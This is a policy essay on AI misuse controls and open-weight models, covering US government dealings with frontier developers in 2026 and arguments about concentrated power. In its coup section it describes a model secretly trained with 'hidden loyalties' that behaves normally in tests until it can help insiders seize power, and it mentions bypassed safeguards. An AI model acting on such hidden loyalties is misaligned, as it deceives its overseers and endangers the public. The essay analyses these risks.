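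Delaying open-weight models helps incumbents as much as defenders. If distillation safeguards lengthened the gap between open and closed models from six months to nine, hospitals and software maintainers would have three more months to prepare for each new hacking capability, and Anthropic and OpenAI would have three more months to charge for each new model without a cheap alternative. Interconnects, a newsletter that favours open models, called the distillation debate largely a regulatory capture campaign, arguing that the only solutions under discussion would greatly benefit the companies that proposed them.

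### Whether mandatory testing would be a ban

Amodei presented testing as an alternative to a ban. Testing could still amount to a ban on an open-weight model if the model would be too dangerous without its safeguards. A regulator can let the developer of a closed model rely on monitoring and classifiers, but it has to assume that somebody will remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

| | Harmless without safeguards | Dangerous without safeguards |
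|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Passes | Can pass if the company controls access well |
| Open-weight model | Passes | Fails, unless its safeguards survive tampering |

A test would add some cost and delay to the release of most open-weight models but would not prevent it. Amodei would also exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities. The test would in effect ban any open-weight model that crossed the danger threshold, while a closed competitor with the same capability could still be sold.

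The strongest open-weight models may soon reach that line. If regulators drew it at the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, and open-weight models matched that ability between March and June 2027, open-weight developers would have to stop there while closed developers continued. Customers could still use cheap open-weight models for ordinary tasks, which would limit prices. But closed companies would compete only with one another at the frontier.

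Two choices could make the rule harsher than necessary. The first is to hold developers responsible for every later alteration of their models. This would amount to a ban on open-weight models at any level of capability, since nobody can control what strangers do with a file. Developers could meet a standard based on a test like OpenAI's, in which experts try to make the model as dangerous as they can before release. The second choice is to keep the danger line where it is even after defenders have repaired the weaknesses that made a capability dangerous.

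Developers may also find safeguards that survive release. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training. Such methods could keep dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model that the developer leaves out of the published version. If these methods withstood determined fine-tuning, an open-weight developer could pass a strict test.

A test required only in America would have the same gap as an American licence, because foreign developers could still publish their weights abroad. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that models from any country should have to pass safety tests to gain access to the American market. Moonshot would then have a commercial reason to submit its models. But Amodei accepts that testing has to be global to work. He thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons, which threaten it as well.

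### Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers

The companies behind the July letter argued that openness makes AI safer, as it did with open-source software, because more people can find and repair flaws. Amodei thought openness was at least as likely to make AI less safe. In cybersecurity there is evidence for both views.

Open-weight models are valuable to defenders who have no special access to closed ones. Fable 5 passes hacking requests to an older model, and approval for Anthropic's or OpenAI's stronger tools takes time. A small security team can run GLM-5.2 immediately and keep its records private. When OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fight them off, according to The Decoder.

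However, attackers can often use a new tool faster than defenders can. David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough. An attacker needs only one weakness, while a defender has to find many and install the fixes. The slow patching of the flaws that Mythos found suggests that fixing flaws is harder than finding them. Open models may well benefit a cloud company that can update all its servers in a day, but they probably won't benefit a hospital with equipment that nobody has updated for years.

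The comparison with open-source software is least convincing for biology. Amodei's example is a model that could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Publishing such a model would let many more scientists work on defences, but it would not speed up clinical trials or vaccine production much. The case for restricting open release is therefore much stronger for a model that has shown this ability in a test than for one that makes software flaws easier to find.

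## How controls bind governments and leading developers

Amodei proposed testing both open and closed models before release. To do this, a government has to see a model early and understand what it can do, and officials can rarely do this without the help of the company that built it. The company needs the government to let it sell the model, and may also want military contracts. In 2026, the US government and the leading developers settled many of these matters by negotiation, with almost no new law.

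### What each side can offer and withhold

American officials have to ask developers for an unreleased model unless the president invokes the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the interest of national defence. No other American law lets the government demand one. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that an executive order can't create a duty to hand one over.

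The government also wants to use the models. The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to the models where appropriate. In May, the Defense Department announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

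Developers want uninterrupted sales and protection for their secrets. The June order promises confidentiality to those that hand over a model, and makes it official policy to protect American intellectual property from foreign theft. Developers can also advertise a completed review to cautious customers.

The balance of power between governments and developers depends partly on how many developers there are. If the Pentagon could buy from only one company, it would have to accept that company's terms, but with several to choose from, it can drop one and turn to the others. Officials therefore have a strong position when a few rivals want the same contracts, but a weak one when those rivals refuse together.

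### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Early in 2026 the department designated the company a "supply-chain risk" (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress (CAP), a liberal think tank, reports that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, and that the administration has since fought over the designation in federal court.

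A military buyer can reasonably decline a product that comes with limits on its use. Calling the seller a security risk goes further, because it may also deter other customers.

The dispute shows that the state does not always protect incumbents. Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May, lost the business despite its size. But the business went to another incumbent, so the market was no more open than before. Other developers have now seen that setting conditions on military use can lose them business.

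### The order of 2 June

Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes how, by early May, Mythos had led the White House to prepare to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. On 5 May, according to the accounting firm EY, CAISI announced that several developers had voluntarily agreed to let it see their models before release.

The companies influenced the executive order that followed. An early draft asked for 90 days' access to new models. The administration shelved a draft after White House officials and the industry objected, and the version Trump signed asks for up to 30 days, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports.

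A developer can ask whether the order covers a model it is still building. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities. The jointly chosen partners get access only after the 30 days, so the public may wait longer than that.

The order's bar on licensing covers only its own section on frontier models. Officials can't read that section as permission to create a compulsory licence, but they keep every power that other laws give their departments. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), published by the lobbying firm BGR, Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the industry. He added that companies still feared the voluntary system would become mandatory.

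### The export licence

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used one of those existing powers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic would need a licence to provide Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreign person in the United States. Anthropic faced penalties if it didn't comply, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*.

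An official told Axios that another company had reported that Mythos's safeguards could be bypassed. The administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and sent the letter when that failed. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding.

The rule applied only to foreigners, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic therefore cut off every customer. American security teams that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws also lost access, so the government hurt the defenders it meant to protect.

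In late June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

Anthropic promised to show future models to federal authorities before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. The company already had a testing agreement with CAISI, part of Lutnick's department, but he had acted anyway. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is and a shared plan for responding.

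Officials gained earlier access, while Anthropic regained its sales and got a part in writing standards that other developers may have to meet. A common scale would help the whole industry if it doesn't favour the four companies' own products.

### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still under the export rule. Instead, it released a limited preview to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said in its announcement, which CAP quotes, that it did this at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company was working towards a general release as fast as it could. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

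CAP infers that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. That is likely, though OpenAI may also have thought the request was sensible, since it had restricted its strongest hacking tools before any official asked it to.

### The framework that nobody outside can read

On 4 August the White House presented its finished testing framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. The companies agreed to it, but the administration does not plan to publish it. Outsiders know about it mostly from unnamed sources, including one quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

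By these accounts, the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but defines neither condition clearly. Developers submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies review it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and the developer's employees have only limited access. These restrictions would partly fill a gap in many licensing proposals, which don't cover what a company does with a model before releasing it.

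The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, so their developers avoid the delay, which could help them catch up. But some fear that banks and hospitals will prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. The exclusion also weakens the framework as a misuse control, because a criminal can download Kimi K3 whether or not American officials have tested it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that a rulebook known only to the companies can't protect the public. The administration can fairly reply that publishing its hacking tests would help attackers and let developers train for them. However, De Mooy points out that the government has for decades published thresholds in its export rules, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods secret. Officials could likewise list the AI abilities that trigger a review and keep the tests secret.

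### The September accord and the SI Force

The accord of 29 September is less demanding of the companies than the framework because it doesn't involve government approval of any model. Besides the external auditor and the board committee, it calls for an internal team to check that each company's monitoring of its models works, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The monitoring should cover hacking, biological and chemical risks during both training and use, and the board committee should make sure the company fixes any problems.

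The six signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump compared the accord to a constitution. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start".

In early October, Trump announced an AI policy task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. The name uses the term he had just ordered federal agencies to adopt in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force and that its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

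The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day work period that ends in mid-February 2027. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

The accord had no dates until December, when the task force and the companies agreed on some. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold its first board review. These pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

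A company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one, so the government's testers at CAISI (which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) could provide a useful second opinion. But their independence is now in doubt. CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If that office also negotiates with the companies, it could have reason to want mild reports on cooperative developers and harsh ones on difficult developers.

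### Whether this amounts to licensing

CAP argues that these steps together form a de facto licensing system. It says the president decides which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when it can be released to the public, although Congress never gave him that power. Critics on the right have used similar language, including Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

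The administration's answer relies on the wording of the order, which calls the framework voluntary and says it creates no licensing requirement. At the signing of the accord, Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). An official told Axios in June that Trump did not want to hurt the industry. On this view, the letter to Anthropic responded to one security problem and stopped applying once officials had dealt with it.

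The order and the events of the following weeks differ in several ways.

| | Order of 2 June | June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before general release | Not required | OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 until officials agreed |
| Length of the restriction | Up to 30 days of government access | 18 days for Fable 5, 12 for GPT-5.6 |
| Early users | Developer and government choose together | More than 100 American organisations for Mythos 5, a small group for GPT-5.6 |
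| Consequence of refusing | None | Anthropic declined to pause and then needed an export licence |

A request can be voluntary in law and still be very hard to refuse. A developer that thinks only of money will comply if

cost of complying < chance of punishment × cost of punishment

In an invented example, a month's delay would cost a large developer $300 million and an export order would cost it $3 billion. The developer will accept the delay if it thinks the chance of an order is otherwise above 10%. After 12 June any developer had reason to raise its estimate of that chance, even if no official threatened it. A startup worth $1 billion that would lose $10 million in a delay and everything in a shutdown would have reason to accept the delay even if the chance of a shutdown were only about 1%.

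CAP's description therefore fits the leading closed developers in June and July. Anthropic released Fable 5 against the administration's wishes and lost it three days later, and OpenAI waited for permission. But two cases are limited evidence of a system, and CAP itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The terms have been secret since August, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer could now refuse a review without consequences. Hashim and colleagues described December's MONITOR Act, a licensing bill, as putting the practice into law, which implies they thought it had continued.

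Open-weight developers seem to be outside the arrangement, so it is not a licensing system for AI as a whole. According to Axios, Sacks secured the bar on licensing because he thought a licence would let the biggest companies capture their regulator. The informal arrangement carries a similar risk, because it has no published rules and the biggest companies are the ones that negotiate it.

CAP also warns of political abuse. The government could secretly give the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, early access to a new model before an election. It could also hold back one company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. CAP presents both examples as hypothetical, and no evidence shows that either has happened. If the criteria were public, a rejected applicant could at least check its treatment against them.

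### The cryptography findings

In December the US government came to depend on two developers for knowledge about its own security. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

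The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). In their statement of 5 December, the companies described restricted access to the findings and new safeguards against using the models to develop attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

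The case for secrecy is stronger here than for most AI research. Networks take years to change their encryption, and a published attack could expose them in the meantime. But the NSA also breaks codes to collect foreign intelligence, so it could gain from a weakness that few others know about. The NSA's director also decides which models the June order covers, so it is harder for a developer to refuse a request from the agency.

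A pause would work only if nobody else made the same discovery. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because no one can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Two developers had just found weaknesses independently, which supports her point. A pause would also leave OpenAI and Anthropic as the only companies with this knowledge, while university cryptographers who could help replace the weak algorithms would not know where to look.

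### Who is not in the room

**Smaller developers.** Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the August framework. De Mooy thinks the list of approved organisations may be the most consequential part of the process. About 100 organisations were on it by August, and the government has published no criteria for joining. Researchers and small firms have nothing comparable to a frontier model to bargain with, so they can only wait for an invitation.

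**Congress.** The order, the export letter, the framework and the accord all came from the executive branch. Several senators wrote to the administration to ask for details of the framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Until Congress passes one of the pending licensing bills, the next president can change the whole arrangement without a vote in Congress.

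**Courts.** Anthropic and the government have been able to fight over the supply-chain designation before judges because it is a formal decision. A request to delay a launch leaves much less for a judge to review, especially if the company has agreed to it. Informal pressure can therefore be gentler than a legal order and also harder to check. De Mooy would require a written explanation of each decision and an appeal to another authority. She would also let a developer release its model when the review period ends, unless officials named a legal power to stop it. (The same rule in OpenAI's proposal would make review weakest when testers are busiest.)

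Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to De Mooy. CAISI later published results for the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so any such instruction did not stop all publication. American customers would benefit from similar reports on the closed models they use most. Universities, health systems and banks learnt in June that they could lose access to one of those models without warning, and they had no part in the talks that restored access.

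**Allied governments.** The export letter applied to every country outside the United States, and Axios reported no exception for allies. It covered Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards. When the American government began to restore access to Mythos 5, it started with American organisations. The June order gives foreign governments no part in choosing trusted partners. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency learnt of the new cryptographic weaknesses from an American briefing. An ally could protect itself against another cut-off by keeping open-weight models on its own computers. But most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and in July they were still well behind the American models at the hacking tasks a government would most want them to do.

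## From fewer developers to concentrated power

By the autumn of 2026, a few companies and officials were deciding who could use the strongest AI models. Whether this threatens political freedom depends on what they could do with those models and who could stop them, and market share measures neither. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large passenger jets, and airlines may pay more as a result, but neither company can use its jets to choose a government. A developer that sells nothing has no market share, yet its managers could endanger a democracy if they had a model that could break into any government's networks.

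### Howard's argument

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that licensing frontier models could create an imbalance of power severe enough to destroy society. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, was replying to *Frontier AI Regulation*, in which Anderljung and colleagues had presented licensing as an option. His argument has six premises:

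1. A capable model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm.
2. A regulator that wants such a guarantee therefore has to keep people away from the model itself and let them use only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.
3. People with the full model can do far more than the service's customers. They can fine-tune it, study its weights and use it to build better models, which widens their lead.
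4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, nobody without full access will be able to compete with those who have it.
5. Ambitious or ruthless people will therefore train their own models, steal the weights, or take jobs at the companies and government offices that control access.
6. Large differences in power have historically led to violence and the subjection of whole societies, and people may be unable to undo them.

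Howard concludes that licensing would keep the strongest models from the law-abiding public while big companies, governments and criminals used them. He limits the argument to a future in which AI becomes extremely powerful. He thinks that if progress levels off, licensing would be unnecessary and might lead to some regulatory capture, which society could live with. His objection therefore applies most strongly in the future where the case for licensing is also strongest.

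The first premise is true, but a control can be worth having even without a guarantee. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Developers could still publish the weights of most models under such a law, so Howard's second premise would hold only for the few that the government blocked.

Evidence for the third premise is better than it was in 2023. In a company test, OpenAI's model for approved security teams completed nearly all the advanced hacking requests, while the public version completed almost none. The gap is much smaller in everyday work such as coding.

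The fourth and fifth premises are hard to reconcile. If thieves can easily copy the weights, many people will soon have them, and Howard's list of future owners includes anyone who downloads a copy from hackers. That world would be dangerous, but a few companies would not rule it. If companies can keep the weights secure, power may stay with them, but the control also keeps the model from criminals. Howard put the cost of training at about $100 million, which any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could pay. A serious competitor to OpenAI now needs tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips. This makes concentration more likely than it would be at Howard's figure, and evasion harder.

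Howard offers little evidence for the sixth premise, and nuclear weapons fit it poorly. Only nine states have them, yet American presidents have not used them to rule Americans. But sufficiently capable AI might help collect taxes, guard prisons and arrest journalists, which nuclear weapons can't do.

Instead of licensing models, Howard would regulate risky uses, hold the people who cause harm liable, and require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. He would also secure dangerous equipment, such as machines that print DNA. He accepts that open source is "not a silver bullet". He also wrote that society had time to learn before it regulated, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. Models that find weaknesses in the internet's cryptography make that forecast look far too low, which weakens his case for waiting.

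### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes more precisely how a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. AI that is broadly more capable than people could remove several obstacles that have stopped past coups.

Anyone who seizes power needs soldiers, police and officials to obey. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow abandoned their coup after three days, partly because special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament. A leader whose military robots followed only his orders wouldn't face such a refusal, and he could use AI to keep ministries running if their staff went on strike.

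Misuse controls leave this danger mostly unchanged, because it depends on how far armies and ministries replace their staff with AI and on whose orders the AI follows. Even in a country with 20 developers, the government could buy an obedient AI army from one of them. Competition can even make a developer's refusal a weaker check on the government. When Anthropic refused some military uses of its models, the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers.

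**Hidden loyalties.** The head of an AI company, or a few engineers, could train a model to secretly serve them. The model would behave normally in tests and daily use until it had a chance to help them take power. That chance might come quickly if the army had put the model in charge of weapons.

A misuse control can make this more or less likely. A law that gives outside testers access to a model could expose a hidden loyalty, but only if they look for one, and most proposals direct them to test for hacking and biological weapons risks. A control that drives out developers makes hidden loyalties harder to find, because fewer independent people have the skill to recognise them. It also increases the damage one could do if every ministry then has to buy from the same company. Limits on open-weight models leave outsiders fewer models to examine, although finding a hidden loyalty in a model's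 weights is difficult even for experts.

A few people could keep exclusive access to an AI that surpasses everyone else at hacking, weapons design, persuasion and political strategy. Instead of immediately attempting a coup, they could use the AI to gain money, influence and allies until nobody could stop them.

Selective access makes this more likely because it gives some people a capability that others lack. So does a licensing law that blocks a model's release but lets the developer use it internally. The danger grows the longer the restriction lasts and shrinks as more independent organisations get access. Glasswing's roughly 200 partners include competitors and foreign organisations, so a conspirator at Anthropic would not be the only one with Mythos's hacking skills. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December are more worrying because very few people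 know what they are, although there is no evidence that anyone has abused this knowledge.

Identity checks on cloud customers can affect exclusive access without giving anyone a stronger model, because officials could use the records to find a rival project and shut it down.

### The unilateralist's curse

These dangers seem to favour having many developers, but if a single release can cause a disaster, each additional developer makes it more likely that somebody will make a mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this is true even if everyone means well.

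In their model, N people can each take an action that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them want to act only if the action does more good than harm. Each estimates its value separately, and their errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low. The most optimistic person decides the outcome, because one is enough. If each has a probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the probability that somebody takes it is:

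P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Bostrom and colleagues examine an action whose harm equals one standard deviation of the errors in people's estimates of its value, which makes p, the chance that any one person acts, about 16%. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

Suppose that AI developers are more careful and each has a 5% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous model. The chance that at least one does so is 23% with five developers and 64% with 20. Now suppose that a compulsory test catches four out of five such mistakes, cutting each developer's chance to 1%. With 20 developers, the chance of a dangerous release is then 18%, about the same as with four developers and no test. A good test could therefore protect the public as much as removing 16 of the 20 developers.

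The formula's weakest assumption is that developers judge risk independently. They read the same research and use many of the same tests, so they tend to agree, and adding another developer raises the risk by less than the formula implies. A compulsory test also creates a shared weakness, because if it misses a danger in one model, it may miss the same danger in all of them.

The same mathematics applies to vetoes. If five agencies could each block a model, and each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a safe one, a safe model would be blocked 41% of the time. A licensing system with many veto-holders would therefore reject too many models, even if every official acted in good faith.

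Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies, none of which requires a monopoly. People can share their evidence, hold a vote, follow the law, or act only when the benefit looks well above zero. In 1974 American microbiologists paused their work on recombinant DNA until scientists could discuss its safety, and they agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975. AI developers could do something similar, though antitrust law may limit what competitors can agree to.

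The paper also concedes that people who acted alone have often done good. Its main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would probably have opposed it. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, bases its argument on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons.

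Ellsberg's leak is especially relevant to concentrated power because it exposed what a government wanted to hide. An engineer who revealed a hidden loyalty in a military AI would be doing the same. Having many independent developers means more people might release something reckless, but also that more people might expose an abuse.

### Racing and safety

Competition can also change how careful each developer is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival, from 0 (it doesn't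 care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster).

Consider the version in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its better chance of winning is worth εse/µ. The extra risk costs it ε/n, because it has a 1/n chance of winning anyway and its own precautions matter only if it wins. A team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

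s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en)

This holds when µ is less than en; otherwise every team chooses complete safety. With µ and e both equal to 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose from recklessness.

The risk depends on e multiplied by n, so halving the enmity reduces it as much as halving the number of teams. For five teams, either change lowers the risk from 80% to 60%. A law requiring every team to keep its safety level, s, at 0.9 or higher would also help by capping the risk at 10%, however many teams took part.

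Adding teams can even make the race safer when each team knows its own capability but not the others', and skill matters much more than cutting corners. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.

In the model, a single team never causes a disaster, because it has no reason to hurry. Real monopolists can be careless, and a government project may hurry because of a foreign rival. Armstrong and colleagues also count only disasters that result from a lack of precautions, so a dictator building an AI that did exactly what he wanted would count as a success.

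Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired 338 participants, and in each round every player chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe advanced a player one step. Unsafe advanced them one and a half steps and earned more immediately, but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

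The researchers had expected players to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players chose Unsafe more often when they were behind and when their opponent had just chosen it. Winners also tended to choose Unsafe more often than losers. These patterns are tentative because the researchers looked for them after their planned hypotheses had failed. Every race had two players, so the experiment can't show how people would behave in races with more.

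If companies behave the same way, entrenchment could make the leader more careful and its pursuers more reckless. That would do more harm than good if the pursuers were foreign companies outside the reach of the law. But competition doesn't always reduce safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable products can change the result.

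### When one person is enough

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most far-reaching argument for control. He imagines that the physicists of the 1930s had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. No government could have collected all the glass and batteries, and eventually somebody would have destroyed a city.

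Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and they have no dependable way to solve global problems together. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them too. Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that global output falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom argues that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true.

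If such a technology existed, reducing the number of dangerous people would help little. Bostrom suggests that halving their number might lower the risk by only 5 or 10%, because one person might be enough. States would have to stop every attack while it was still being prepared. He describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones and AI watches for suspicious behaviour. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, which in total is less than 1% of the world's output. Dealing with states that refused to take part would require strong global governance.

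Bostrom acknowledges that this surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government could become a single point of failure. He doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. Someone might therefore accept the hypothesis but still fear surveillance and world government more than the technology.

He also suggests a milder measure for biology. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of anyone being able to buy a DNA synthesis machine. Closed AI models work similarly, since the developer keeps the model and screens requests. The argument supports this arrangement for a model that would let almost anyone start a pandemic, but not for one that only makes fraud easier.

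### One developer, several or many

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The note tentatively concludes that merging the Western projects would probably be harmful because it would concentrate power, but stresses that the answer is very unclear.

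Merging the projects would concentrate power further for several reasons. The merged project would have no Western competitor with the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. Without competition, it would have less reason to sell its best models, so the public's AI would be weaker relative to the project's. It would also have closer ties to the US government, since a president can supervise one project more easily than five. Legal checks could offset some of this, but a government can repeal a rule more easily than it can create a competitor.

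Merging Western AI companies would reduce racing among them but might not reduce racing with China. A single American project could pool the companies' chips, gain a larger lead and then have time to pause. But China might centralise as well, and bureaucracy might slow the American project down. It is also unclear whether merging would reduce theft. One project has fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it is also a more valuable target.

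Forethought does not examine a world with many developers. The table gives a rough comparison based on the models above. It assumes that each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous model, and uses the racing model with no information and µ = e = 1. The last column assumes that one developer tries to abuse its power and each of the others has a 30% chance of exposing it. The 5% and 30% figures are invented.

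| Developers | At least one dangerous release | Disaster in the racing model | An attempted abuse goes unexposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 10% | 50% | 70% |
| 5 | 23% | 80% | 24% |
| 20 | 64% | 95% | 0.1% |

Going from one developer to five makes an abuse much harder to hide and adds 18 percentage points to the risk of a dangerous release. Going from five to 20 improves detection less and adds 41 points to that risk. On these assumptions, several developers are a better compromise than one or 20, unless the racing model is roughly correct. A compulsory test would make it safer to have more developers. The figures also assume that developers are independent. Five companies that share investors, depend on the same cloud provider or set their policies together might expose an abuse no more often than two independent ones would.

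People who agree on all these probabilities may still disagree about the best number of projects, because they fear different outcomes. The note favors several projects partly because it puts the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%. A reader who thinks that chance is much higher, or who expects cheap biological weapons, has more reason to want one project. The note also argues that either arrangement would be far better if governed well than if governed badly. How lawmakers supervise developers may therefore matter more than the number of developers.

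A field of several developers may shrink. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, if AI accelerates its own development enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. It also considers a future in which bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores the option of governments developing AGI together. That would avoid giving one country sole control, but the world would still depend on a single project's internal checks.

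### Centralisation after a disaster

A government can also concentrate power after a disaster that controls might have prevented. Bostrom expects that if a few cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If criminals used an open-weight model to start an epidemic, a president could probably nationalise the leading developers or ban private training with little resistance.

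Someone whose only concern is concentrated power might therefore still support a misuse control. Ignoring the small chance that both routes occur, a control lowers the overall risk of concentration if

risk the control creates < reduction in the chance of disaster × chance that a disaster leads to lasting centralisation

Suppose that a licensing law has a 2% chance of causing lasting concentration of power by itself, and that half of all disasters would lead to such concentration. If the law lowers the chance of a disaster from 10% to 4%, it removes 3 percentage points of concentration risk and adds 2, so it is worthwhile. If it lowers that chance only to 8%, it removes 1 point and still adds 2. A weak control can therefore be the worst choice for someone who fears concentrated power, because it adds to that risk without preventing many disasters.

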